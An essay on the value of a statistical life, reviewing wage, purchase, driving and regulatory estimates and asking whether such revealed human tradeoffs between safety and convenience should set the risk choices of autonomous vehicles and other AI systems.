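# Whether revealed tradeoffs between safety and convenience should set an AI system's priorities

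## How a price on safety is read from what people do

People routinely accept small risks of death in exchange for money, time or comfort. A driver who goes faster on the highway gets home sooner but is slightly more likely to die on the way. A car buyer who declines an optional safety package saves money but accepts extra risk for as long as they drive the car. Autor (2004), in *Safety Regulation and Value of a Statistical Life*, treats safety as a good like any other, which people get by giving up "time, adventure, money, convenience".

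Economists use choices like these to estimate what people will pay for safety, and governments use the results to decide which safety rules justify their cost. AI systems now face the same tradeoff. Software that drives a car has to pick a speed, and any speed trades time against risk. Its designers have plenty of evidence of how human drivers make that tradeoff, but it is not obvious that they should copy it.

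### The value of a statistical life

The value of a statistical life (VSL) is the money people trade for a small change in their risk of death, divided by that change in risk. Suppose 10,000 people each face a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying from some hazard this year, and each would pay $1,000 to remove it. Removing the hazard would prevent one death on average, and the group would pay $10 million in total, so the VSL is $10 million per death avoided. Dividing one person's $1,000 by the 1/10,000 risk gives the same figure, though nobody in the group needs to have that much money.

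The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses the VSL to weigh pollution rules. Its *Mortality Risk Valuation* gives a similar example, in which 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 risk of death, and this too comes to $10 million. The two examples agree only because the payment falls in proportion to the risk. That may be a fair approximation for small risks, but it breaks down for large ones. Wolff's *What is the value of preventing a fatality?* shows this with a game of Russian roulette. A player might accept a one-in-two-million chance of death for one pound. Multiplying both numbers by a million gives a fifty percent chance of death for a million pounds, which the same player could refuse without being irrational. So a VSL derived from small risks can't safely be applied to large ones.

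### Statistical lives and identified lives

EPA says the $10 million figure does not estimate what a person or group would pay to prevent the certain death of a particular individual. The agency has proposed replacing the term "value of a statistical life" (VSL) with "value of mortality risk reduction", measured in dollars per one-in-a-million chance of death. A VSL of $10 million would then be stated as $10 per person for each such "micro-risk". The arithmetic is the same, but the new form is harder to mistake for the price of a life.

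The economist Thomas Schelling introduced the older term in 1968. According to Banzhaf (2014), in *Retrospectives*, Schelling hoped to avoid the moral difficulty of valuing lives by talking about risks, but this made the difficulty worse. Schelling knew that people respond very differently to lives and to risks. Schelling (1968), in *The Life You Save May Be Your Own*, imagined a six-year-old girl who needs thousands of dollars for an operation that will keep her alive until Christmas. Many strangers will mail money to help her. But if the same people hear that without a sales tax the state's hospitals will decline and a few more patients will die, hardly any of them will give money.

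The girl is an identified life. The extra hospital deaths are statistical lives: small changes in risk, spread over many people nobody can name, that add up to a death on average. Rescuers of trapped miners rarely discuss the cost, as Wolff points out, while the same society will reject a mine-safety measure as too expensive. Some people think this is inconsistent, but a defender of the VSL can answer that the people in the two cases have different things at stake. Someone who buys a smoke alarm is paying for slightly better odds out of an ordinary budget, whereas a trapped miner stands to lose their life, and no payment to the miner could make up for that.

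The line between statistical and identified lives is not always clear. Wolff gives the example of British roads, where about 3,500 people a year were dying at the time of writing. Officials could predict the next year's total to within a few hundred, but not who would die. Engineers who set a car's following distance are also dealing with statistical lives, but when a pedestrian steps out in front of that car, one particular person is in danger, whether or not the software can identify them. Goodall (2016), in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, warns against using the VSL where death is nearly certain, and suggests that the value a vehicle's software assigns to a life should rise steeply as death becomes more likely.

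### Behavior, answers and deliberation

A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from what someone did. Suppose the driver in the earlier example saves six minutes by speeding up, values time at $20 an hour, and takes on an extra one-in-ten-million chance of death. The driver has gained $2 of time, at a rate of $20 million per death. Economists can call this the implied value of the choice, meaning the VSL at which the time saved exactly offsets the added risk. It is only a ceiling on the driver's own VSL. A driver with a VSL of $30 million would have counted the risk as a $3 loss and slowed down, but one with a VSL of $5 million would also have sped up. For a driver who stays slow, the same figure is a floor. Narrowing the range between ceiling and floor takes many choices at different rates. The method is appealing because people have spent real money or time, but its weakness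 is that they seldom buy safety by itself. The safer of two cars may also have the better image.

A stated preference comes from what someone says in a survey or an instruction. In a survey, researchers describe a small reduction in risk, hold everything else fixed, and ask what people would pay for it. No money changes hands, and very small probabilities confuse almost everyone. Wolff reports that people say they would pay more for a reduction when a researcher splits it into two steps, and sometimes the same for a large reduction as for a small one. Autor expects the question to horrify people, and so expects little from asking it. The OECD, an organization of mostly high-income countries, does use surveys in its estimates, along with observed behavior. A passenger who tells a car "take it easy, I'm not in a hurry" has also stated a preference, though without giving a number.

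In a deliberative method, people receive information, hear reasons and discuss before they judge. A town choosing a speed limit this way might show residents the crash records, let cyclists and delivery drivers make their case, and then hold a vote. The residents could well choose a limit that many of them later break. Neither their vote nor their driving is automatically the better guide to what they want, but they at least vote after looking at the risks. The survey questions in *Position* (2026), a paper on AI that mirrors human reasoning, describe a related standard, under which a system's decisions match those a person would make with sufficient time and information. That standard leaves out the discussion, and somebody still has to find out what the person would have decided.

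### Why a machine cannot avoid the choice

A safety tradeoff is the rate at which a person or machine gives up money, time or comfort for lower risk. It is written λ when measured in dollars per death avoided. Any machine that acts under risk applies some safety tradeoff, as a human driver does. When one option is faster and another is safer, choosing the faster one sets an upper limit on λ, and choosing the safer one sets a lower limit. A car that refused every avoidable risk would have an infinite λ and would never drive. A machine's choices may not all fit a single λ. The OECD observes that government decisions also put an implicit value on the risk of death, even when no official writes one down, and that these values vary considerably from case to case.

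Most of these choices are routine. Goodall lists a car's position in its lane, how much room it leaves a pedestrian and how closely it follows the vehicle ahead. Each carries a little risk, and software repeats each one so often that a small imbalance causes crashes.

Sometimes engineers write the tradeoff down. Goodall reproduces a table from a Google patent about a car stuck behind a truck that hides the traffic light. The car could move left for a better view, at some risk of a collision. The software multiplies the magnitude of each bad outcome by its probability to get a penalty. Hitting a pedestrian has a magnitude of 100,000 and a probability of 0.001 percent, for a penalty of 1. A collision from behind has a magnitude of 10,000 and a probability of 0.03 percent, for a penalty of 3. Interfering with a planned right turn has a magnitude of 50, which is 1/2,000 of the magnitude for hitting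 a pedestrian, so it weighs as much as a 1-in-2,000 chance of hitting one. Goodall cautions that the magnitudes are only examples and that Google may never have used them. Still, an advantage of writing the numbers down is that readers can see this rate of exchange and object to it.

Tesla's supervised driver-assistance software, FSD, has a cruder written version of this tradeoff. American drivers can choose among modes from Sloth to Mad Max, Claims Journal (2026) reports, while European drivers get a "Speed Offset" that permits speeds above the legal limit. *Tesla FSD Just Got The Green Light From Germany* (Nedelea) reports that in talks with Tesla in September 2026, Germany's transport ministry agreed to an excess of up to 10 percent, conceding that small excesses can smooth traffic flow. *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026) reports that in November the Dutch vehicle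 authority approved cutting the European maximum from 50 percent to 10. With crash data and a value for time, an analyst could convert a percentage over the limit into a λ.

A machine can also learn its tradeoff from data. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) allows for explicit instructions, machine learning or a mixture of both. A car trained to copy human drivers will copy their following distances, and therefore the risk those drivers were willing to take.

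A tradeoff may also stay implicit until somebody measures it. In *Fast or Accurate?*, Cooper and Levy (2022) describe one deep in the engineering of autonomous vehicles, between the accuracy of a computation and its speed. They want policymakers to have tools for seeing how manufacturers make that tradeoff. Language models make implicit tradeoffs too. For *Cash or Comfort?* (2025), researchers offered six models between €0.10 and €1,000 to accept waiting, extra distance, hunger or pain. Llama, Gemini and DeepSeek accepted modest sums, while Claude and GPT-4o required considerably more for the same discomforts.

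*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2026) examined choices about danger rather than comfort. The researchers gave six models from 2025 and 100 people three tasks: steering a drone, triaging patients and investing money. In each task, the model first reported how risky the situation was and then chose an action, so the researchers could distinguish a model that misjudged the risk from one that recognized it and accepted it. Five of the six models kept the same order, from most cautious to most aggressive, in all three tasks. The exception, Grok 4, was the most aggressive with the drone and the most cautious in the other two. Five models is a small sample, and a fixed order among models is a weaker finding than a fixed rate of tradeoff within each. Still, the result suggests that a model can have a stable attitude toward risk even if no one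 has measured it.

### Three claims

The case for taking a machine's safety tradeoff from human behavior rests on three claims:

1. People's behavior contains a stable tradeoff.
2. A machine can recover the tradeoff that lies behind behavior.
3. A machine should act on the tradeoff it recovers.

Each condition can fail while the others hold. Stability fails for a person who rides a motorcycle to save on parking but pays a lot for bottled water to avoid a trace of some carcinogen. An observer who knew all the risks, prices and beliefs involved might correctly infer $2 million per death from the motorcycle and $30 million from the water. Recovery has worked, and a single rate might have been a good basis for action, but this person does not have one. That is not necessarily foolish, since EPA sees good evidence that people will pay more to avoid cancer than to avoid an accident. Rates also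 vary widely across workers. Wolff cites labor-market estimates from $0.7 million to $16.3 million in 1997 dollars.

Inferring a person's tradeoff from their behavior can fail even when the tradeoff never changes. In an old philosophical example that Wolff borrows, a person who drinks hemlock may want to die, or may want a long life and believe that hemlock is a vitamin drink. Similarly, a driver with a steady λ of $10 million who believes that speeding adds a one-in-ten-million chance of death will speed whenever the time saved is worth more than $1. If the true risk is one in a million, an observer who assumes that the driver knows it will infer a λ of $1 million, which is too low by a factor of ten. Inverse reinforcement learning, the main technique for inferring goals from observed behavior, requires some assumption about what people believe. Sun and colleagues could ask their subjects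 for a risk estimate before every decision, but a log of someone's driving doesn't include those estimates.

In the remaining case, the driver's tradeoff is both stable and easy to read. An owner who picks Mad Max every morning has made a consistent choice that a car could learn in a week. But part of the danger is third-party risk, which falls on people who did not choose the action and do not gain from it. The owner's habits don't show what pedestrians would accept. In *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026), the European Transport Safety Council called on the European Commission and member states to reject the speed offset altogether, however many drivers might want it. Risk analysts were already arguing between 1969 and 1978 over whether risks are acceptable because people have lived with them.

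Speeding is an easy case because the law already forbids it. Goodall describes a harder case from another patent, in which a car with a large truck on its left and a small car on its right shifts toward the small car. A nervous human driver might do the same, but the car presumably does it because a crash on that side would do less harm overall. Over millions of miles, truck drivers would have slightly fewer crashes than the people in small cars, none of whom agreed to this.

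## What wages, purchases, driving and regulation imply about preventing a death

People trade safety against money, time or comfort when they take a dangerous job, buy a smoke alarm or drive faster, and governments make similar tradeoffs when they write safety rules. Both the money involved and the change in risk are hard to observe. Payroll records show what a roofer earns, but not how much of it is pay for danger. Someone who buckles a seat belt gives up a few seconds and some comfort, which an economist has to convert into dollars.

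The results are also in dollars from different years. US consumer prices rose about 70 percent between 2000 and 2022, so a VSL of $7 million in 2000 dollars is close to $12 million in 2022 dollars.

### Wages

Few people would take a dangerous job if it paid no more than a safe one that was otherwise the same. Adam Smith noticed this in 1776, and economists call the extra pay for danger a compensating differential. This extra pay is hard to see in raw wage data because the best-paid jobs also tend to be the safest. Viscusi (1993) explains in *The Value of Risks to Life and Health* that richer people buy more safety, as they buy more of most things. A bank manager, for example, earns more than a roofer and is less likely to die at work. Measuring the extra pay requires comparing the roofer with a similar worker whose job differs only in its danger.

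Viscusi and Aldy (2003), in *The Value of a Statistical Life*, start from a simple model of the worker's choice. A worker earns a wage w and has an accident with probability p. U(w) is the worker's utility (well-being, in economists' terms) without the accident, and V(w) is the utility with it. Expected utility is then

(1 − p)U(w) + pV(w)

If p rises slightly, the wage has to rise too, or the worker is worse off. The rise that leaves the worker equally well off, per unit of added risk, is

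dw/dp = [U(w) − V(w)] / [(1 − p)U′(w) + pV′(w)]

The fraction divides the harm the accident does to the worker by what one more dollar is worth to them on average across the two outcomes. So workers ask for more money when the accident would be worse or when an extra dollar matters less to them.

Making a workplace safer costs employers money, so a firm that leaves a job dangerous can pay more for it and earn the same profit. Each worker takes the best combination of pay and risk on offer, and economists observe only that combination. The slope of a line fitted through thousands of these points is the market's rate of exchange between pay and risk. At any point, it equals both the extra pay that worker requires for slightly more risk and the amount the employer saves by allowing it. The line does not show how much a particular worker would want for a much riskier job. An office clerk, for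 example, might require far more than miners earn to work in a mine.

A hedonic wage study estimates the line with a regression. Viscusi and Aldy give the usual form:

wᵢ = α + Hᵢβ₁ + Xᵢβ₂ + γ₁pᵢ + γ₂qᵢ + γ₃qᵢWCᵢ + pᵢHᵢβ₃ + εᵢ

- wᵢ is the hourly wage of worker i, and α is a constant.
- Hᵢ stands for the worker's personal characteristics, such as education, experience, age and union membership.
- Xᵢ stands for characteristics of the job, such as its industry and the physical effort it takes.
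- pᵢ is the yearly risk of death in the job, and qᵢ is the risk of a nonfatal injury.
- WCᵢ is the insurance benefit due to the worker after an injury. The equation multiplies it by qᵢ because the benefit is worth more where injuries are likelier.
- pᵢHᵢ allows the pay for fatal risk to differ between kinds of workers.
- εᵢ is everything else that affects the wage.

The regression finds the values of α, β and γ that best fit the data. The important one is γ₁, the risk coefficient. Suppose for now that the pay for risk is the same for everyone, so that the pᵢHᵢ term drops out. Suppose also that p counts deaths per 10,000 workers a year, and that γ₁ comes out at 0.35. One more death per 10,000 workers then goes with 35 cents more an hour, or $700 over a working year of 2,000 hours. Ten thousand such workers would together receive $7 million for one additional expected death, so the VSL is $7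 million. In general,

VSL = γ₁ × 2,000 × 10,000

Many studies use the logarithm of the wage instead. γ₁ is then a proportional change, so the economist also has to multiply by the average wage. At $20 an hour, a coefficient of 0.0175 again gives about 35 cents and a VSL of $7 million. With the pᵢHᵢ term back in the equation, the slope is γ₁ + Hᵢβ₃, so union members, for instance, can have a different VSL from other workers.

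The premium is small compared with everything else that affects pay. Between 1992 and 1995, according to figures that Viscusi and Aldy compiled, 13.4 of every 100,000 American construction workers died on the job each year, against 3.6 in retail. At a VSL of $7 million, the difference is worth $686 a year, or about 34 cents an hour. Researchers have to use regression to separate those 34 cents from the effects of skill, effort and bargaining power. They usually have to use the average risk for a whole industry, so they assign a construction firm's bookkeeper the same risk as its roofers.

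Viscusi and Aldy reviewed more than 30 studies of the US labor market. Half of them put the VSL between $5 million and $12 million in 2000 dollars, with a median of about $7 million and a full range of $0.5 million to $20.8 million. Michael Moore and Kip Viscusi matched wages from one 1982 survey to two government counts of workplace deaths, and got $3.2 million with one count and $9.4 million with the other. Estimates also vary with the danger of the job. In six regressions that Viscusi and Aldy compared, workers with a yearly risk of death of about 1 in 100,000 had VSLs of $12 million to $22 million, and those with a risk of about 1 in 10,000 had VSLs of $10 million to $18 million. Most studies of occupations where about 1 worker in 1,000 died each year gave less than $5 million.

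The VSL depends on whose wages are in the sample, so Viscusi and Aldy warn against treating it as a universal constant that better research would eventually pin down. Railroad workers between 1893 and 1909 accepted risk at a rate of only about $150,000 per death in modern dollars. But Viscusi and Aldy expect one person to show the same tradeoff in different settings, as long as the risks are of the same kind and the person can freely choose how much safety to buy. If they are right, people have the stable tradeoff that a machine would need to find.

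Soldiers deciding whether to reenlist provide a more direct test, because the Army offers a specific sum for staying. Greenberg, Greenstone and colleagues (2021), in *The Heterogeneous Value of a Statistical Life*, studied about 430,000 US soldiers who faced this decision between 2002 and 2010. Bonuses varied between occupations and over time, and so did the risk of death. Instead of explaining wages, the researchers modeled each soldier's decision to stay or leave. In simplified form, the appeal of reenlisting is

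a + b × bonus − c × risk

where a covers everything else about Army life. The VSL is c divided by b, the bonus that makes up for one unit of risk. If an extra 1-in-1,000 chance of death discouraged soldiers as much as losing $700 of bonus, the VSL would be $700,000. The actual averages were between $500,000 and $900,000, roughly a tenth of what civilian wage studies find, and soldiers in combat occupations had lower values than the rest. These are people who had already joined an army once, so their tradeoff is a poor guide to anyone else's. It does show how far a large group of adults, making a serious decision about a known sum, can be from the civilian average.

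### Purchases and self-protection

Consumer-market studies use the prices of goods that change the risk of death. For cars, the method is almost the same as for wages. The economist regresses the price of each model on its size, power, reliability, fuel economy and fatal accident rate, and the coefficient on the accident rate gives the price of safety. If one of two otherwise identical cars costs $450 more and lowers the chance of a death by 1 in 10,000 over the years the buyer keeps it, the implied value of a statistical life (VSL) is $4.5 million. One study of this kind estimated the VSL at $3.8 million to $5.4 million, and another at $5.1 million.

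These and other results from Viscusi and Aldy's review appear below, in millions of 2000 dollars.

| Behavior | What people give up | Implied value |
|---|---|---|
| Buying a safer car | A lower price | 3.8–5.4; 5.1 |
| Buying a smoke detector | Money | 0.8; 2.6 |
| Buying a bicycle helmet for an adult | Money | 2.1–4.3 |
| Buying a bicycle helmet for a child aged 5 to 14 | Money | 1.2–2.9 |
| Wearing a seat belt | Time and comfort | 1.0 |
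| Using a child's car seat | Money and time | 0.8 |
| Using seat belts, child seats and motorcycle helmets | Time and comfort | 1.7–9.9 |
| Buying a house farther from hazardous waste | A lower price | 3.2–3.7 (per cancer case) |

A smoke detector is harder to interpret than a car, because a household either buys one or doesn't. Suppose a detector costs $10 a year and lowers the chance of a death in the home by 1 in 80,000. A household that buys one values preventing a death at $800,000 or more, and a household that knows the risk and still declines values it at no more than that. If all households know and face the same risk and half of them buy, $800,000 is the median VSL. If 90 percent buy, it is near the bottom of the range and most people's VSL is higher, possibly much higher. A low figure from a cheap, popular product therefore doesn't mean that its buyers care little about dying.

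With seat belts, the economist has to estimate the dollar cost of buckling up as well as the reduction in risk. Glenn Blomquist, whose 1979 study produced the $1.0 million in the table, assumed that buckling up takes eight seconds and valued the time at a fraction of the driver's wage. Suppose a driver makes 1,500 trips a year. Eight seconds a trip adds up to three hours and twenty minutes a year, worth $50 at $15 an hour. If the belt lowers the driver's yearly risk of death by 1 in 20,000, the implied value of preventing a death is $1 million. If the driver also finds the belt uncomfortable and would pay another $50 a year to avoid the discomfort, the implied value doubles to $2 million, although the driver's behavior is the same. Economists don't observe what drivers would pay to avoid the discomfort, and Viscusi and Aldy consider the available estimates imprecise.

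Buyers near Grand Rapids, Michigan, paid less for houses where contaminated sites raised the risk of cancer. The housing figure, $3.2 million to $3.7 million, is what they would pay to avoid one expected case, so it is comparable to a VSL only if they assumed that the cancer would be fatal.

Medical care may be the most direct purchase of safety, since much of it exists to keep people alive. If a person stops spending at the point where another $1,000 of care would improve their chance of surviving the year by 1 in 1,000, their VSL is about $1 million. But sick people both spend more and die more, so a simple comparison could make care appear to increase the risk of death. Economists address this with an instrumental variable, something that changes how much people spend on care but has no other connection to their survival. Applied to survey data on Americans over 66, linked to their federal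 records, this method gives a mean VSL of about $1 million at age 67. The value is higher for people with better health, more income, more education or a longer life expectancy. A 67-year-old has fewer years to protect than a typical worker, so the figure need not conflict with the wage studies, but it would still be a mistake to apply a construction worker's tradeoff to a retired person's treatment.

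### Driving

In 1987 the US government allowed states to raise the speed limit on rural interstate highways from 55 to 65 miles per hour, and most of them did. Orley Ashenfelter and Michael Greenstone (2004), in *Using Mandated Speed Limits to Measure the Value of a Statistical Life*, worked out what those states gained and lost. For the 21 states with suitable data, the calculation goes as follows:

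1. Average speeds rose by about 2.5 miles per hour, or 4 percent. This is much less than the change in the limit, presumably because many drivers had been breaking the old one.
2. The higher speeds saved travelers about 45 million hours a year.
3. The death rate on these roads rose by about 35 percent, which meant about 360 more deaths a year.
4. Dividing the hours by the deaths gives 125,000 hours saved for each additional death.
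5. At the average wage of a little over $12 an hour, those hours were worth $1.54 million in 1997 dollars.

Ashenfelter and Greenstone treat $1.54 million as an upper bound on the VSL of the states that raised their speed limits, by the same reasoning as for the single driver who speeds up to save six minutes. States that kept the old limit provide lower bounds. The researchers tried to combine the two kinds of evidence to estimate the VSL itself, but the result was too imprecise to be of much use. The upper bound is also uncertain, with a sampling error of about a third of its value.

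The dollar estimate also depends heavily on the value placed on time. Valuing an hour in a car at only half the hourly wage would give $770,000 from the same speeds and deaths. The 125,000 hours saved per life lost don't depend on that value. They equal a little more than 14 years, and a victim aged 40 could normally have expected to live much longer than that.

State governments chose the new speed limit, so the figure reflects drivers' preferences only to the extent that governments did what drivers wanted. Individual drivers chose their speeds under that limit, and their choices also affected people who would rather have gone slower. For an engineer choosing a car's speed, this is probably the most relevant of the behavioral studies, since it measures the same tradeoff on real roads. Its upper bound, however, is well below the usual estimates from wages.

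### Regulation

The cost per life saved of a safety rule is the rule's cost, minus any savings it brings, divided by the number of deaths it prevents. A rule that costs $50 million a year and prevents ten deaths a year costs $5 million per life saved. If officials know this and care only about those lives, adopting the rule implies that they value preventing a death at $5 million or more, and rejecting it implies $5 million or less. But safety rules also prevent injuries and illness, and some laws require agencies to protect health regardless of cost, so an implied value may not match anyone's actual judgment.

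Schelling's student Jack Carlson made some of the earliest calculations of this kind in 1963, using two US Air Force decisions. The decision about when a pilot should bail out of a damaged plane rather than try to land it implied a value of $270,000 per pilot. The decision about an ejection capsule for the B-58 bomber implied a value between $1.17 million and $9.0 million. The same organization's decisions therefore implied values for its own pilots' lives that differed by a factor of at least four.

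The cost per life saved varies much more among civilian rules. Viscusi reports estimates that the economist John Morrall published in 1986. Fire protection in aircraft cabins cost $200,000 per life saved, and side-door protection in cars cost $1.3 million. Asbestos rules cost $89.3 million per life at the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and $104.2 million at EPA. An OSHA proposal on formaldehyde would have cost $72 billion per life. Viscusi calculates that if the United States had spent its entire national product on preventing fatal accidents, it would have had an average of $55 million for each one. The country could afford a few rules that cost more than that per life, but it could not have spent as much to prevent every fatal accident.

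The $89.3 million for OSHA's asbestos rule is for a 1986 standard that tightened an earlier one. The first standard, from 1972, cost $7.4 million per life. Each further reduction in risk tends to cost more than the last, so the cost per life depends heavily on whether an analyst considers a whole program or only its latest step. These rising costs also limit what a government could gain by moving money between programs. The money needed to save one life under the 1986 asbestos rule would save 68 at the side-door rate, but only if improving car doors could save that many more lives.

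*Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Cost-Effectiveness* (1995), a much larger comparison by Tammy Tengs and colleagues, collected estimates for 587 ways of preventing early deaths in the United States. Some saved more money than they cost, while others cost more than $10 billion per year of life saved. The median was $42,000 per year of life. It was $19,000 for medical measures, $48,000 for preventing injuries and $2.8 million for controlling toxic substances. These figures are three decades old, and they are not VSLs, because they are per year of life and preventing one death usually saves many years. At $42,000 a year, preventing the death of someone with 20 years left costs $840,000. The country also had not adopted all 587 measures, and the cost of an unused measure doesn't show what its supporters or opponents think a life is worth.

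US practice changed in January 2026. EPA had valued cleaner air by estimating how much pollution a rule would prevent and how many fewer people would die, then multiplying the deaths avoided by the value of a statistical life (VSL). In its economic analysis of new limits on nitrogen oxides from gas-burning turbines, EPA wrote that it "is no longer monetizing benefits from PM2.5 [fine particle pollution] and ozone" (quoted in the newspaper The Republic). The agency said it would keep quantifying emissions but leave out the dollar values until it has enough confidence in the modeling. The turbine rule itself is minor, as EPA (2026) expected it to raise costs for only three of about 44 new, modified or rebuilt turbines a year.

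Some accounts of the change went further. Feldscher (2026) wrote in *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution* that the agency would now consider only the costs to industry. EPA denied this in a press statement carried by Newsday, saying it still considers and values effects on health. The law firm Arnold & Porter reads the change more narrowly in *Cost Benefit Analysis in Clean Air Act Rulemaking* (2026), as a halt while EPA looks for other techniques.

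EPA said it objected to false precision in estimates of air pollution's effects, not to the VSL. *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, from the environmental economics institute Resources for the Future, quotes the agency's argument that its older figures inspired more confidence than the science could support. EPA also complained that those figures lacked ranges, but it could have added them. When costs are in dollars and benefits are in tons of pollution, readers can't tell whether a rule is worth its cost, and they can easily treat the missing dollar figure for benefits as zero. EPA also claimed that ending greenhouse gas standards for vehicles would save $1.3 trillion, but *EPA's Misleading Claim of $1.3 Trillion in Deregulatory 'Savings'* (McDonald, 2026) points out that this figure leaves out all the benefits of the standards.

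The halt appears to still be in place. EPA set no date for ending it, and in mid-2026 the agency corrected technical and typographical errors in the turbine rule but left the rule in force, according to EPA's *New Source Performance Standards Review for Stationary Combustion Turbines* (2026). Outside economists still do the calculations that EPA has halted. In November 2026, Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* estimated the air-pollution cost of repealing standards for cars and power plants at about $780 billion.

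### The estimates side by side

The OECD's *Mortality Risk Valuation in Policy Assessment*, published in 2025, combines more than 50 years of research on the value of a statistical life, covering both revealed and stated preferences. Excluding extreme values, the data contain 3,963 estimates from 276 studies, all in 2022 dollars and adjusted for purchasing power between countries. For work published since 2009, the researchers registered their search plan in advance, found 1,561 records and kept 156 studies.

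A plain average would give too much influence to studies that report dozens of estimates. The main analysis therefore treats each estimate as a sum of parts:

estimate = overall mean + method effect + study effect + estimate effect + sampling error

The model gives less weight to imprecise estimates and accounts for similarities among results from the same study or method. The model's overall mean for recent studies is $5.5 million, with a mean of $7.1 million in high-income countries and $0.9 million in the rest.

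In recent work, the mean is $5.7 million for revealed preferences and $5.1 million for stated preferences. The OECD takes this as a sign that the two approaches largely measure the same thing. But the closeness depends on how one averages, as these means for recent studies show (in millions of 2022 dollars):

| Way of averaging | Revealed preferences | Stated preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Every estimate counts equally | 6.5 | 7.3 |
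| Every study counts equally | 8.1 | 5.3 |
| The OECD's model | 5.7 | 5.1 |

Surveys give the higher value in the first row and the lower value in the other two. The plain averages are also very sensitive to outliers. Restoring the extreme values raises the survey mean in the first row from $7.3 million to $60 million. The model handles such problems better than a plain average, so its result deserves the most weight, but it is weaker evidence of agreement than it appears from the two numbers alone.

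The larger gaps are between methods within each family. Pooling old and recent studies, the OECD reports a mean of $8.4 million for wage studies and $3.5 million for consumer-market studies, although both rely on real behavior. Among surveys, the mean is $6.5 million for choice experiments, in which people pick between options that differ in cost and risk, and $4.2 million for contingent valuation, in which they say what they would pay for a particular reduction in risk. The revealed-preference mean is close to the stated-preference mean partly because low values from purchases offset high values from wages. The consumer-market figure is the least certain of the four, because only nine of the 55 recent revealed-preference studies with usable values used that method and the OECD does not know why its results are lower.

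These differences affect anyone who wants to build an average human tradeoff into a machine. They don't show that individuals are inconsistent, because the workers in one study are not the car buyers in another. If a car can save its passenger six minutes, worth $2, and λ is set at the wage studies' $8.4 million, the car should accept up to a 1-in-4.2-million additional chance of a death to save that time. With λ at the consumer-market studies' $3.5 million, it should accept up to 1 in 1.75 million, or 2.4 times as much risk.

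## Why the implied values disagree

Suppose an analyst infers a value of $3 million per death from one roofer's job choices and $9 million from another's. If the two roofers want different things, both figures are right, and an average would describe neither roofer. If the $3 million roofer had no other job offer, the figure reflects the local labor market more than the roofer's preferences. If that roofer believed the job was safer than it was, the figure reflects a mistake, which the roofer would probably rather have an AI system correct than copy. If the analyst used poor data on how dangerous each job was, the roofers may not differ at all.

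Economists have some evidence for all four explanations. Several can apply to the same estimate, and few studies separate them cleanly.

### Differences in what people want

The OECD's *Potential VSL adjustment factors* measures how much more richer people pay for safety, using a regression on 3,870 estimates from 49 countries. The simplest version is

log(VSL) = a + e × log(GDP per person)

where a is a constant and e is the income elasticity, the percentage by which the VSL rises when income rises by 1 percent. The OECD's estimate of e is about 1.1, and most of its other models give 1 or slightly more. At an elasticity of 1, a country with an eighth of another's income has an eighth of its VSL, so income could account for most of the gap between the $7.1 million mean in high-income countries and the $0.9 million mean elsewhere. The link is weaker within the United States. *Income elasticities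 and global values of a statistical life* puts the elasticity there at 0.5 to 0.7, which means that doubling a worker's income raises the VSL by 40 to 60 percent.

Two people who fear death equally can have very different values of a statistical life (VSLs), because a dollar is worth more to a poorer person. A low VSL among poor people therefore doesn't mean that they mind dying less.

Age also affects the VSL, but economists disagree about how. Older people have fewer years left to protect but often more money to spend on protecting them, so theory alone doesn't settle whether their VSL should be higher or lower. *Adjusting the Value of a Statistical Life for Age and Cohort Effects* (2008) compares US workers in 2000, using fatality rates that vary with age. The VSL is $3.7 million at ages 18 to 24, $9.7 million at 35 to 44 and $3.4 million at 55 to 62. Part of that variation reflects birth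 year rather than age. Correcting for birth year flattens the curve, which then peaks at $7.8 million at age 46.

Earlier wage studies had implied that the VSL turns negative before retirement, at age 42 in one case, which would mean that middle-aged workers were willing to pay for more danger. Kniesner, Viscusi and Ziliak (2004), in *Life-Cycle Consumption and the Age-Adjusted Value of Life*, suspected that these studies had left out a variable. When they added household spending to a wage regression for 1,875 men, the VSL rose until about age 50 and then declined, but it stayed higher for the oldest workers than for the youngest. Both studies find a peak in middle age but disagree about how far the VSL falls afterward.

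People may also care how they would die. Scotton and Taylor (2011), in *Valuing risk reductions*, tested this with records of all fatal workplace injuries in the US from 1992 to 1997. They calculated separate homicide and accident risks for about 490 combinations of occupation and industry, and matched them to the wages of 43,261 better-paid workers. With broad controls for the type of job, the implied value of preventing a death was $74 million for homicides and $7 million for accidents. With finer controls, the homicide figure fell below $8 million and was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. When Scotton and Taylor left out managers and sales staff, who often deal with the public and may work at night, the homicide figure was roughly $30 million under every set of controls.

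Scotton and Taylor consider this suggestive, which seems fair for an estimate that varies so much. The OECD finds a steadier cancer premium of about $2 million, but its data contain too little information about the cancers to support an adjustment.

Workers in dangerous jobs also differ from everyone else. *Value of Statistical Life Analysis and Environmental Policy* (Dockins, Maguire and colleagues, 2004) summarizes for EPA how Dan Black, Jose Galdo and Liqun Liu studied a long-running survey of young Americans. People who admitted using illegal drugs tended to hold riskier jobs, and people with high scores on a military aptitude test tended to hold safer ones. If the dangerous jobs go to people who mind danger least, the extra pay in those jobs will be too low to attract anyone else. That may partly explain why soldiers' reenlistment decisions imply such low values.

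### Limits on choice

A choice reveals a tradeoff only among the options the person had. A worker whose alternative is unemployment may take a dangerous job that pays no more than a safe one, even though the worker would have asked for $2 an hour more to take it if a safe job had been available. An observer who assumes a safe job was available will infer that the worker puts no value on safety.

Scotton and Taylor left low-paid workers out of their main sample, partly because many of them can't easily move to better jobs. Cashiers, service-station workers and taxi drivers face some of the highest risks of homicide at work, and immigrants appear to hold many of these jobs. When the researchers included low-paid workers, in a sample of about 116,000 full-time workers, wages fell as the risk of homicide rose, and in some versions of the analysis the decline was statistically significant. This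 is probably because people with few options end up in jobs that are both dangerous and badly paid, rather than because workers are willing to give up pay for a greater chance of being murdered. But the data don't record English proficiency or immigration status, so the test can't separate a lack of job offers from other disadvantages that would lower a worker's pay anywhere.

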